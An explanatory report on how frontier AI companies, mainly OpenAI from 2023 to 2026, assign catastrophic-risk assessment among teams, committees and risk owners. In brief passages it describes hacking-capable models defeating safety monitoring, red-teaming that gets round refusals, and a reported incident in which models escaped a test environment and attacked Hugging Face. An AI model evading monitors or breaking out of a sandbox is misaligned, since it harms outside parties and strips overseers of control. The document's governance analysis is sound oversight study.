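# How frontier AI companies organise internal assessment of catastrophic risk: dedicated teams and distributed responsibility

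## What internal catastrophic-risk assessment involves and who can do it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. In catastrophic-risk assessment, they try to establish whether a model could contribute to very large harm, such as a terrorist attack with a disease agent, a cyberattack that disables a power grid, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. They do this before they release a model and for as long as people use it. Much of the work takes place inside the companies, which staff it in different ways. Some keep a standing team for it. Others put a senior employee in charge of each subject, or leave the work to the groups that build products, under central rules.

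Since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies have published documents that describe their approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the median was 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment of any of its peers on each point would have scored 75%. The gap between these two scores was wider for governance than for any other area.

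### What counts as catastrophic

The threshold for "catastrophic" varies, even inside one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on the gravest risks, applies to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 300 people and did little economic damage would meet the threshold in the legal document but not the one in the company's own policy. The first version of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, also put economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it described the number of victims only as "many individuals".

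OpenAI justifies the high bar by saying that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, while the rest of its safety work deals with smaller harms. The two documents also cover different risks. OpenAI's policy tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The legal document adds the manipulation of public opinion and treats loss of control as a separate category. Readers therefore need to know which definition a company used to interpret its statement that a model poses no catastrophic risk.

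### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a company has trained a new model and suspects that it could help a novice, someone with basic technical training but no experience of pathogens, to make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that general standards divide the handling of such a risk into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and reporting alongside. A slightly finer division into seven steps is more useful for showing who does what, because at an AI company one group often recommends and another decides.

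The work starts with threat modelling, which describes how the harm would come about: who the attacker is, what stops that person today, and which of those obstacles the model would remove. This is used to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers required safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. A model that can work out why a laboratory procedure failed might reach this threshold, but one that only repeats a textbook would not. A further threshold, "Critical", covers models that can help experts with new and highly dangerous agents, or complete the whole engineering process without a human.

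Threat modelling also determines what the company will not test. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are defensible, but whoever applies them has considerable power. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet listed.

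Capability testing comes next. For biological risk, OpenAI tests whether the model supplies sensitive information at five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and whether it can operate relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. Because a determined attacker would try to get past refusals, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best supporting software available. They run automated tests first, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Slower tests can follow, with experts trying to extract dangerous help or with laboratory studies.

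Test results leave plenty of room for judgement. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In its legal-compliance framework, the company adds that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot prove that it has. It also says there that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule out the possibility. Whoever chooses the tests and sets the pass marks therefore influences the final decision.

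If the model crosses the threshold, the company assesses its safeguards, the measures that lower the chance of the capability causing harm. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use and ban the users responsible, or restrict access to people whose identity it has verified. Each safeguard needs its own test. Red-teamers, who are employed to attack the system, measure how much effort it takes to get round the refusals, and others check how fast human reviewers act on an alarm. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk. The engineers who built a safeguard usually know its weak points best, but they also have the most reason to believe that it works.

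Someone must then put the evidence together and recommend release, further testing or stronger protection. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does this. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse that decision. A recommendation on the novice case can rest on the biology and the safeguards alone, but the person who decides on release accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf while facing pressure from customers and competitors.

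Assessment continues after release. OpenAI lists automated detection, human review and investigations among its methods for finding misuse, and every six months it considers whether the published reports on its most capable models need an update. In the running example, a newly discovered way round the model's refusals could invalidate a judgement that was sound at release.

The last step, checking that the process was followed, concerns the company more than the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of checks. An auditor would ask at the model level whether the biology tests captured what a novice really gains from the model, at the system level whether the logs record the misuse that the monitoring team hopes to catch, and at the governance level who could have overridden the release gate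 and whether anyone did. Checks on the model go out of date fastest and cost the most. Checks on governance are cheap and stay current longer, but the paper found little evidence that anyone was carrying them out, as outside evaluators mostly examined particular capabilities and safeguards.

### Four ways to assign the work

In their pure form, four designs divide these steps as follows.

| Design | Steps it usually holds | Steps it usually leaves to others |
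|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team: a standing unit that covers all subjects | Threat modelling, capability testing, judging safeguards | The release decision, and most monitoring after release |
| Risk owner: a named person answerable for one subject | Everything from threat modelling to the recommendation, within that subject | The release decision, and risks that span subjects |
| Product groups: the parts of the company that build and ship models | Capability testing, safeguards, monitoring, often the release decision | Thresholds and general rules, which a central office writes |
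| Review committee: senior staff from several departments | The recommendation, sometimes the release decision | All gathering of evidence |

Checking the process appears nowhere in the table, because a body that holds the other steps would be checking itself.

The main advantage of a dedicated team is that the same people see every subject, which matters because risks interact. OpenAI describes one way this might happen. A model that is skilled at hacking and can work unaided for long periods could get past the monitoring that the company relies on to track every other risk. In the running example, the system that should have caught the novice would then fail for a reason that no biologist had thought to test. The weakness of a dedicated team is that its members neither build the product nor decide what happens to it, so they may learn late that plans have changed.

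A risk owner brings expertise, and everyone knows who made the judgement if it turns out to be wrong. But the biology owner and the cyber owner can each do good work while neither is responsible for the interaction between their subjects. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how gaps of this kind open when two teams each assume that the other is dealing with a risk. Ordinary companies have this problem too. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards from the Institute of Internal Auditors, warns that company-wide risks become harder to detect when each department keeps its information to itself.

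Product groups know the model and its users, and can repair a safeguard the same day. But the central office that writes their rules depends heavily on what they choose to report. A review committee depends on those reports even more, because it runs no tests of its own. However, it is easy to set up, and it can have a lawyer, a security chief and a scientist examine the same evidence.

In practice, companies mix these designs. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team, and the company also had an advisory committee. Among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined, Microsoft had the clearest named risk owners and OpenAI had the strongest advisory committee. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had the only formal risk committee at management level. None of the twelve documented a full central function to coordinate the whole process.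 Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments as they stood in 2025, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

### Accountability and independence

Accountability and independence both matter when comparing such arrangements. There is accountability when an identifiable person or body must answer for a judgement and bears consequences for it. Assessors are more independent the less their pay, promotion, reporting line and evidence depend on the people who want the model released.

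Accountability and independence often don't go together. In the running example, the head of the product group that wants to launch the model signs the release. This person would clearly be responsible after an attack, which may well make them more careful. But they have also promised a launch date and may also stand to earn a bonus from it. A biologist who has no stake in sales and reports to the board can judge the risk more freely, but cannot stop the launch and is unlikely to take the blame for someone else's decision.

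Internal auditors make this separation a rule. To protect their independence, they make no management decisions and do not vouch for anything they were recently in charge of. They are still accountable to the board, but for the quality of their audits rather than for management decisions. Some arrangements lack both independence and accountability. For example, a committee would lack both if its members all reported to the head of the launch and it kept no record of who argued what.

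Independence also depends on access to information, not only on reporting lines. An assessor who reports to the board is less independent if they see only the test results that the launch team selected. Schuett gives this as an example of poor information flow within a company, noting that risk staff might not realise that the business side has selected what reaches them.

### The three lines model

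Many large organisations, especially banks, organise these roles using the three lines model. The first line runs the business and manages the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. In its position paper on the model, the IIA stresses that the lines are roles, not departments, so one team or even one person can have both first-line and second-line duties. It also acknowledges that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Internal audit comes closest to full independence because the board hires and dismisses its head and approves its work plan.

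Schuett applied the model to AI companies. His first line included research leads and product managers, and above them the executive in charge of research or products. He advised against splitting that top role between executives, since this could dilute responsibility. His second line had two main parts. One was a risk management team, with a chief risk officer responsible for the risk management process, and the other was legal and compliance staff, who reported to a chief compliance officer or chief legal officer. He thought large technology companies should not create a new team for AI risk alone, because responsibility might become scattered, and preferred to expand the existing risk team's duties. Smaller research laboratories usually had no such team, so they would have to create one or give the task to people elsewhere in the company.

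Assessment inside product groups belongs on the first line. A dedicated team is on the second line while it tests models that other people build, but it moves closer to the first if it also designs the safeguards it judges. Risk owners are on the first line if they manage the risk by controlling the safeguards and having a say in the release, and on the second if they review and challenge colleagues' plans. Stelling and colleagues were uncertain how to classify Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because the company's framework gave the officer the power to approve releases but did not make clear which of these two roles the officer had. A review committee that advises is on the second line, even if its members otherwise work on the first, but it becomes part of management if it takes the release decision.

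The IIA revised the model in July 2026 but kept its core structure, as Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The second line now provides "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". The governance writer Norman Marks, who doubts in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the model changes any board decision, objects that this wording would cover much of the finance department. His objection has some force for AI companies, because nearly every safety researcher supplies expertise and support. A company could therefore claim a well-staffed second line in which nobody has the standing to challenge a launch.

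There is also no good evidence that the model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of this, only research on internal audit by itself. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk, and it concerned ordinary company audits, not dangers such as biological weapons. The model is still useful, mainly because it shows what is missing. None of the four designs supplies a third line, and when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' documents, seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, received zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

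## OpenAI from 2023 to mid-2026: a dedicated team and an advisory group

From late 2023 until July 2026, OpenAI had a dedicated team that gathered evidence and an internal committee, the SAG, that advised on it. The chief executive had the final say throughout, subject to the board. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the team's name from its written policy, the team's head moved to other work, and the committee took on more of the governance. In July 2026, OpenAI reassigned the work to senior staff by risk subject.

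### The Preparedness team

OpenAI announced the team, called Preparedness, in October 2023 as part of its contribution to the UK's AI Safety Summit. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from MIT, led it. OpenAI wanted the team to test its models, attack them in internal red-teaming exercises and forecast how dangerous later ones would become. The team would cover four subjects: persuasion aimed at individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt. It would also write a policy on what the rest of the company should do with its findings. To find risks that its own staff had missed, OpenAI ran a public competition with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds of entries, and about 70% of the entrants stressed that AI could make malicious people more persuasive.

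In a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed the new Preparedness team between OpenAI's two existing large safety teams. Safety Systems tried to stop people from misusing the company's products, and Superalignment focused on the risk that AI systems might themselves turn against people. Preparedness would track how the harm that bad actors could do with AI changed over time, and work out how to contain it. Madry told his staff that elaborate scenarios helped widen the search for risks, but that the team had to be able to say whether a risk was real yet. He said that a "not yet" needed an especially firm basis, and admitted that the field had little science to provide one.

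OpenAI published the policy on 18 December 2023 as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which gave the team the "on-the-ground work" (OpenAI, 2023). The team designed and ran the evaluations, and repeated them whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It kept a scorecard that graded each risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards. It also monitored misuse, looked for risks not on the scorecard and forecast how the known ones would develop. It reported on this work every month to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. When a risk called for new safeguards, the team collected proposals from other departments and put them to the SAG.

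A worked example in the framework shows how much this left to the team's initiative. In it, the Preparedness team finds a better way to prompt a model, updates its forecasts, and now forecasts that a model still in training will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. The team reports this and asks for a fast-track review. The SAG and the chief executive agree, so OpenAI stops developing the model until it has safeguards that would lower the risk by one level. The team keeps testing monthly, and outside auditors confirm the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

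OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was graded "medium" or lower once the safeguards were in place, and could continue developing one only if every risk was graded "high" or lower. Leadership could still reject a grade, but it would have to do so openly, contradicting a scorecard that the board also received.

Madry said that the SAG would include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams. An audience member objected that a group made up entirely of OpenAI employees has an obvious selection bias. Madry agreed that even brilliant insiders were prone to groupthink, but said that the group existed to organise the company's own deliberations and that outside views would reach it by other routes.

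### A release decision under version 2

OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 on 15 April 2025 and rewrote the framework again after August 2026. Under version 2, a release depends on two written reports.

Staff run the automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for the slower expert and laboratory tests, which OpenAI calls "deep dives". OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" that also depends on how sound the tests were.

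The SAG also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This is a considerable power, because a model outside the framework needs neither report. The day before version 2 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

If the novice model has crossed the threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It sets out each plausible route to severe harm, the safeguards that block that route and how well they performed in tests. It also estimates the residual risk and notes any weaknesses in the evidence. The SAG then has three possible findings:

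1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommends release.
2. It cannot yet tell, and asks for further tests of the safeguards.
3. The safeguards are inadequate, and it recommends stronger ones or a different kind of release, for instance to verified laboratories only.

OpenAI expects the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can. The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain stricter than the competitor.

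The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", the framework's term for the chief executive or a delegate, who makes every final decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and OpenAI expects the chair's post to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions needed within the SAG.

Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". One argument for the rule is that a committee able to delay decisions could hold up an urgent safety measure as easily as a launch. But the rule also allows a chief executive who expects an unwelcome recommendation to decide without waiting for it.

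The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Employees also provide a modest check, because any of them can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A decision to overrule the SAG would therefore be hard to keep secret inside the company.

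### What changed between the versions

Version 2 assigns the evaluations to "our team" and oversight of the framework to the SAG and "the safety organization leader". It does not assign any work to the Preparedness team by name.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the evaluations | The Preparedness team | "Our team" |
| Reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports on covered models, to the SAG |
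| Condition for release | Risk at "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who receives the SAG's recommendations | Leadership, with copies to the board and the Preparedness team | Leadership |
| Who can request a fast-track review | The Preparedness team | "We" |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
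| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | A lower priority than continuous red-teaming |

OpenAI had good reasons for some of these changes. Under the beta, it measured the effect of safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model. It later rightly judged this method flawed, because a model that refuses to answer a tester may still answer someone who knows how to get around the refusal. The grades "low" and "medium" had no practical role. Releases had also become more frequent, so slow tests could no longer be the default. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the Capabilities Report as the old scorecard under a new name.

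The reasons for the changes in who reports to whom are harder to find. Version 2 ends with a log of twelve key changes, which omits both the removal of the team's name and the end of the board's role in choosing the SAG. On governance, OpenAI writes only that it has clarified the process. In practice, the changes weakened early warning. The beta required a named group of specialists to report every month, whether or not a launch was planned, and the board saw the report. Under version 2, reports are tied to particular models, and the board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for more.

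The new condition for release also gave the SAG more discretion, because it now had to interpret "sufficiently minimize" as well as judge the evidence. The framework's scope narrowed in places too. OpenAI moved persuasion, the most popular subject among its competition entrants, out of the framework and into its product policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update overall but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects. Version 2 ties such testing to the access that outsiders will have, for example when the company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

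### The heads of Preparedness

Madry led the team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. According to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, the move came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, with questions about safety. OpenAI said Madry would still do core safety work. Altman announced that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over "as part of unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, Reuters, 2024). A researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would reportedly manage much of the team's work.

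Weng left the company that November. In April 2025 Candela announced that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team that worked on healthcare uses of AI, and by then he was describing himself as the former head of Preparedness. (Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* dates his move away from the team to July 2025, when he announced that he would lead recruiting.)

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had recently reorganised its safety work and consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year OpenAI employee, had chaired the group for two months and, according to the spokesperson, effectively led all the governance work. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, with separate groups for subjects such as evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had therefore partly distributed responsibility more than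 a year before the July 2026 reorganisation.

In December 2025 OpenAI changed direction and advertised for a new head of Preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. Altman warned that the job would be "stressful" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). The advertisement, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, describes a "directly responsible leader" for evaluations, threat models and safeguards, who would run the preparedness strategy "end-to-end" with "a small, high-impact team". The listed duties include making sure that test results inform launch decisions, but not approving or stopping a launch.

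According to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*, Altman named Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, to the post on 3 February 2026. If Candela's account is right, it had been without a permanent holder for about ten months. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* notes that OpenAI had recently rated a new coding model "high" for cyber risk. Scandinaro wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it".

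The effect of this turnover on the team's standing is hard to measure. One former senior employee told a journalist that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. OpenAI could reply that the work continued without him, that Candela was closely involved in preparing version 2, and that a safety process should not depend on one person's reputation. The last point is fair, and yearly rotation in the SAG rests on a similar idea.

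But neither version of the framework allowed the team to block a release. The team's influence therefore depended largely on whether senior people listened to its head, and that trust takes longer to build than the eight or nine months that each of the first two heads stayed. Both moved to other jobs within OpenAI. This is normal in a fast-growing company, but an assessor who expects to move may soon be working for the people whose models they are judging. The long vacancy probably damaged accountability more than the turnover did. The SAG's chair could answer for the recommendations during those months, but nobody was publicly responsible for the whole technical programme.

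OpenAI closed three other safety teams. None was responsible for assessing each model before release, so the closures did not remove a step from that process. The Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The beta framework had named Superalignment among the teams that would propose safeguards, so Preparedness lost a source of advice. The AGI Readiness team advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were ready for AI that outperforms people at most work. OpenAI split it up in October 2024, when its leader,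 Miles Brundage, left. Some of its projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's aims to employees and the public and was later closed too.

### What was independent and what was not

The Preparedness staff had some independence from the product groups, because they belonged to the Safety Systems department and designed their own tests. But the head's pay included equity, which gave the head a financial stake in the company's success. The team also helped to build what it assessed. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, an undated job advertisement that still names the Preparedness team, lists both measuring dangerous behaviour and developing safeguards against it. Under the three lines model, developing safeguards moves the team from the second line towards the first.

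The SAG was even less independent. Its members were OpenAI employees whom leadership appointed to one-year terms, and the person they advised decided whether to reappoint them. Version 2 commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, which helps accountability, but not to recording dissent. It also does not name the members, so outsiders could learn what the group had concluded about a model without knowing who had agreed.

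Oversight independent of management existed mainly at board level, and it took time to develop. When OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Altman, was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Time reported that he left the committee in September, along with the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and several of the company's technical and policy experts. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the new chair. The committee, along with the full board, received the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

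The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, agreed not to object, subject to conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee remains part of the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. No other body at OpenAI was as independent of management and also had the power to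 stop a launch.

It is unclear whether the committee would use that power. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board had in fact dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned, after more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his reinstatement. On balance, that episode supports Weissman's doubt. However, stopping a single model would be a much smaller step than removing the chief executive, and the conditions of 2025 gave the committee clearer legal grounds for stopping one.

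The committee was also small for the range of its work. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said this work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which includes chatbots that harm their users' mental health as well as weapons of mass destruction. Its four members had other careers. Kolter ran a university department, and another member, Adam D'Angelo, was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They relied on briefings from the company's leadership and meetings with its safety staff to learn about particular models. Under the beta framework, the board would have received the Preparedness team's monthly report and the SAG's recommendations directly. Version 2 dropped both commitments, which left the committee more dependent on management for the information it needed to decide when to use its new power to overrule management.

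## OpenAI since July 2026: senior staff responsible for each risk subject

In early July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive, and the head of its Safety Systems department announced that he was leaving. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month and given the team's subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. In both accounts, different senior staff now lead the work on different risk subjects, so OpenAI has risk owners whether or not it disbanded the team.

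### The merger of safety and research

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024. His work there included the preparedness evaluations, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). On 10 July, Wired reported in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) that Heidecke had told staff that week he was leaving, after a reorganisation meant to integrate the safety and research teams.

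Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described the new structure in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who was already vice-president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. She became vice-president of research and safety. Under her, Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head.

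Chen's reasons were that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had much less time before each release, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* recalls earlier signs of this time pressure: in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Assessors who work beside the researchers during training can plan slow tests in advance and ask for changes while these are still easy to make, whereas those who see only a finished model and have a few days to test it can do little about what they find.

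The merger makes safety work less independent, because one executive now answers both for research progress and for the work that may slow it down. Glaese can now settle disagreements between the two sides without anyone outside her part of the company hearing of them, though her background in alignment may well make her sympathetic to safety staff. The change may have been smaller than it looks, however. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

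### The dispute over the Preparedness team

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relays an August report by the Financial Times, says that OpenAI shut the team down at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

OpenAI disputed this, and a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

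OpenAI and the Financial Times's sources therefore agree that the work is divided by subject, but disagree about whether a team still exists. They may partly be using the word "team" differently. It can mean a unit with its own head, whose members plan their work together across all subjects, or everyone who does preparedness work, whoever manages them. OpenAI could have broken up a team in the first sense and still have one in the second. The Financial Times's sources could also have mistaken a change of leader and reporting lines for a closure. It would help to know whether the specialists still share a manager below Jain, a budget and a programme of tests. The job advertisement in which OpenAI names the Preparedness team is undated and may predate July, so it does not show that the team still exists.

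The accounts also leave it unclear where the subject leaders work, which matters more for their independence than whether the team keeps its name. TNW originally reported that they were "inside the teams shipping the product", which would put risk assessment on the first line of the three lines model, among the people who want to launch. But TNW's summary of the Financial Times report places them only in "existing teams", and OpenAI says they report to the head of safety. If OpenAI is right, they are closer to the second line, where specialists challenge other people's plans, although the head of safety herself reported to a research executive under the July memo.

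### The reporting line before and after

Until July, Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, was the person whose main job was to consider all the catastrophic risks together. Heidecke, one level above, also ran the rest of Safety Systems.

OpenAI says the subject leaders now report to Jain, so she is the first manager above them who sees all their subjects. If she has taken on all of Heidecke's job, she also manages the work against everyday misuse of OpenAI's products and has less time to look for connections between the catastrophic risks. Glaese is above her, according to the July memo. The spokesperson's phrase "our head of safety" might mean that Jain's appointment had become permanent by August, or it might be shorthand for her interim title.

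It is less clear who prepares the evidence for the SAG. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which was in force in July, the group received a single Capabilities Report for each model, so someone had to combine the findings on biology, cyber and self-improvement. In version 2, OpenAI identified the evaluators only as "our team", so it could divide the work among new people without changing its policy. The natural arrangement would be for each leader to supply the results for one subject and for Jain or a deputy to combine them, but the spokesperson did not describe this step.

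The step matters most when risks interact, such as when a model's hacking skills could defeat the monitoring that makes its biological risk acceptable. The biology and cyber leaders might each do careful work and still miss such an interaction. Under the old arrangement, Scandinaro was clearly responsible for noticing it. Now the responsibility presumably lies with Jain, or with the SAG if she misses it. The leaders might also share their findings with each other, but they are more likely to do so if it is part of somebody's job.

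Some risks may also have no one responsible for them. The spokesperson listed the three areas that OpenAI tracked under version 2, but mentioned no leader for manipulation of public opinion or loss of control, which the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds. The self-improvement leader could reasonably take on loss of control, since a system that improves itself may become harder to control. Glaese's alignment researchers could also take it on, and each might assume that the other is responsible.

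In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, then leader of the SAG, was making "all of the evaluation calls about what [risk] mitigations are necessary". Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. She may have given up the chair before then, since OpenAI expected the post to rotate. OpenAI did not name the SAG's members in the framework, and it had not named the three subject leaders when TNW published its article. An outsider would therefore not know whom to hold to account for a judgement about a model's biological risk, though an employee could probably find out.

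### Scandinaro's new job

Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of recursively self-improving AI, meaning systems that help build more capable successors, which may then do the same. TNW describes this job as narrower than running Preparedness but probably harder. It is unclear whether he is the self-improvement leader the spokesperson mentioned or does separate research.

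There is a case for giving self-improvement the full attention of a senior safety specialist, because it could speed up every other risk on OpenAI's list and mistakes about it might be hard to correct later. But Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had recruited that winter, had led Preparedness for less than six months. He was also the third head in about two years to move to other work inside the company. If OpenAI did keep the team, he no longer led it.

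### The case for the change and the case against it

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, defended the reorganisation as a way of building safety into model development. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that the company's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Brockman also led OpenAI's product teams and, since July, its sales strategy. He therefore knew how safety work could delay a launch and had an interest in avoiding delays.

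His remarks have a good argument behind them. A central team can end up filing warnings while the engineers carry on. Its members may write assessments without knowing the models well, and engineers can easily dismiss a warning from another department as uninformed. A cyber specialist who works with the people training a model can hear about a new ability the week it appears and help design the protection against it. TNW presents this case alongside its criticism, and adds that many security organisations have spread their specialists among engineering teams for the same reason.

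The critics' main argument is that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. TNW argues that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own employees could point to the old team afterwards, whereas it has been replaced by several people whom the company has not named. The critics also object to the timing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up the team weeks after its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was close to the kind of event that the team existed to anticipate. Jan Leike, the former Superalignment leader, repeated to the newspaper his old charge that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". One of the newspaper's sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball".

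Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it described the reorganisation as streamlining. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. TNW implies that the restructuring shows safety was one of these. The inference is weak because OpenAI kept the work going and gave it to senior people. The timing is also weak evidence of motive, as TNW concedes. A company might reorganise soon after a serious failure because it has learned from it.

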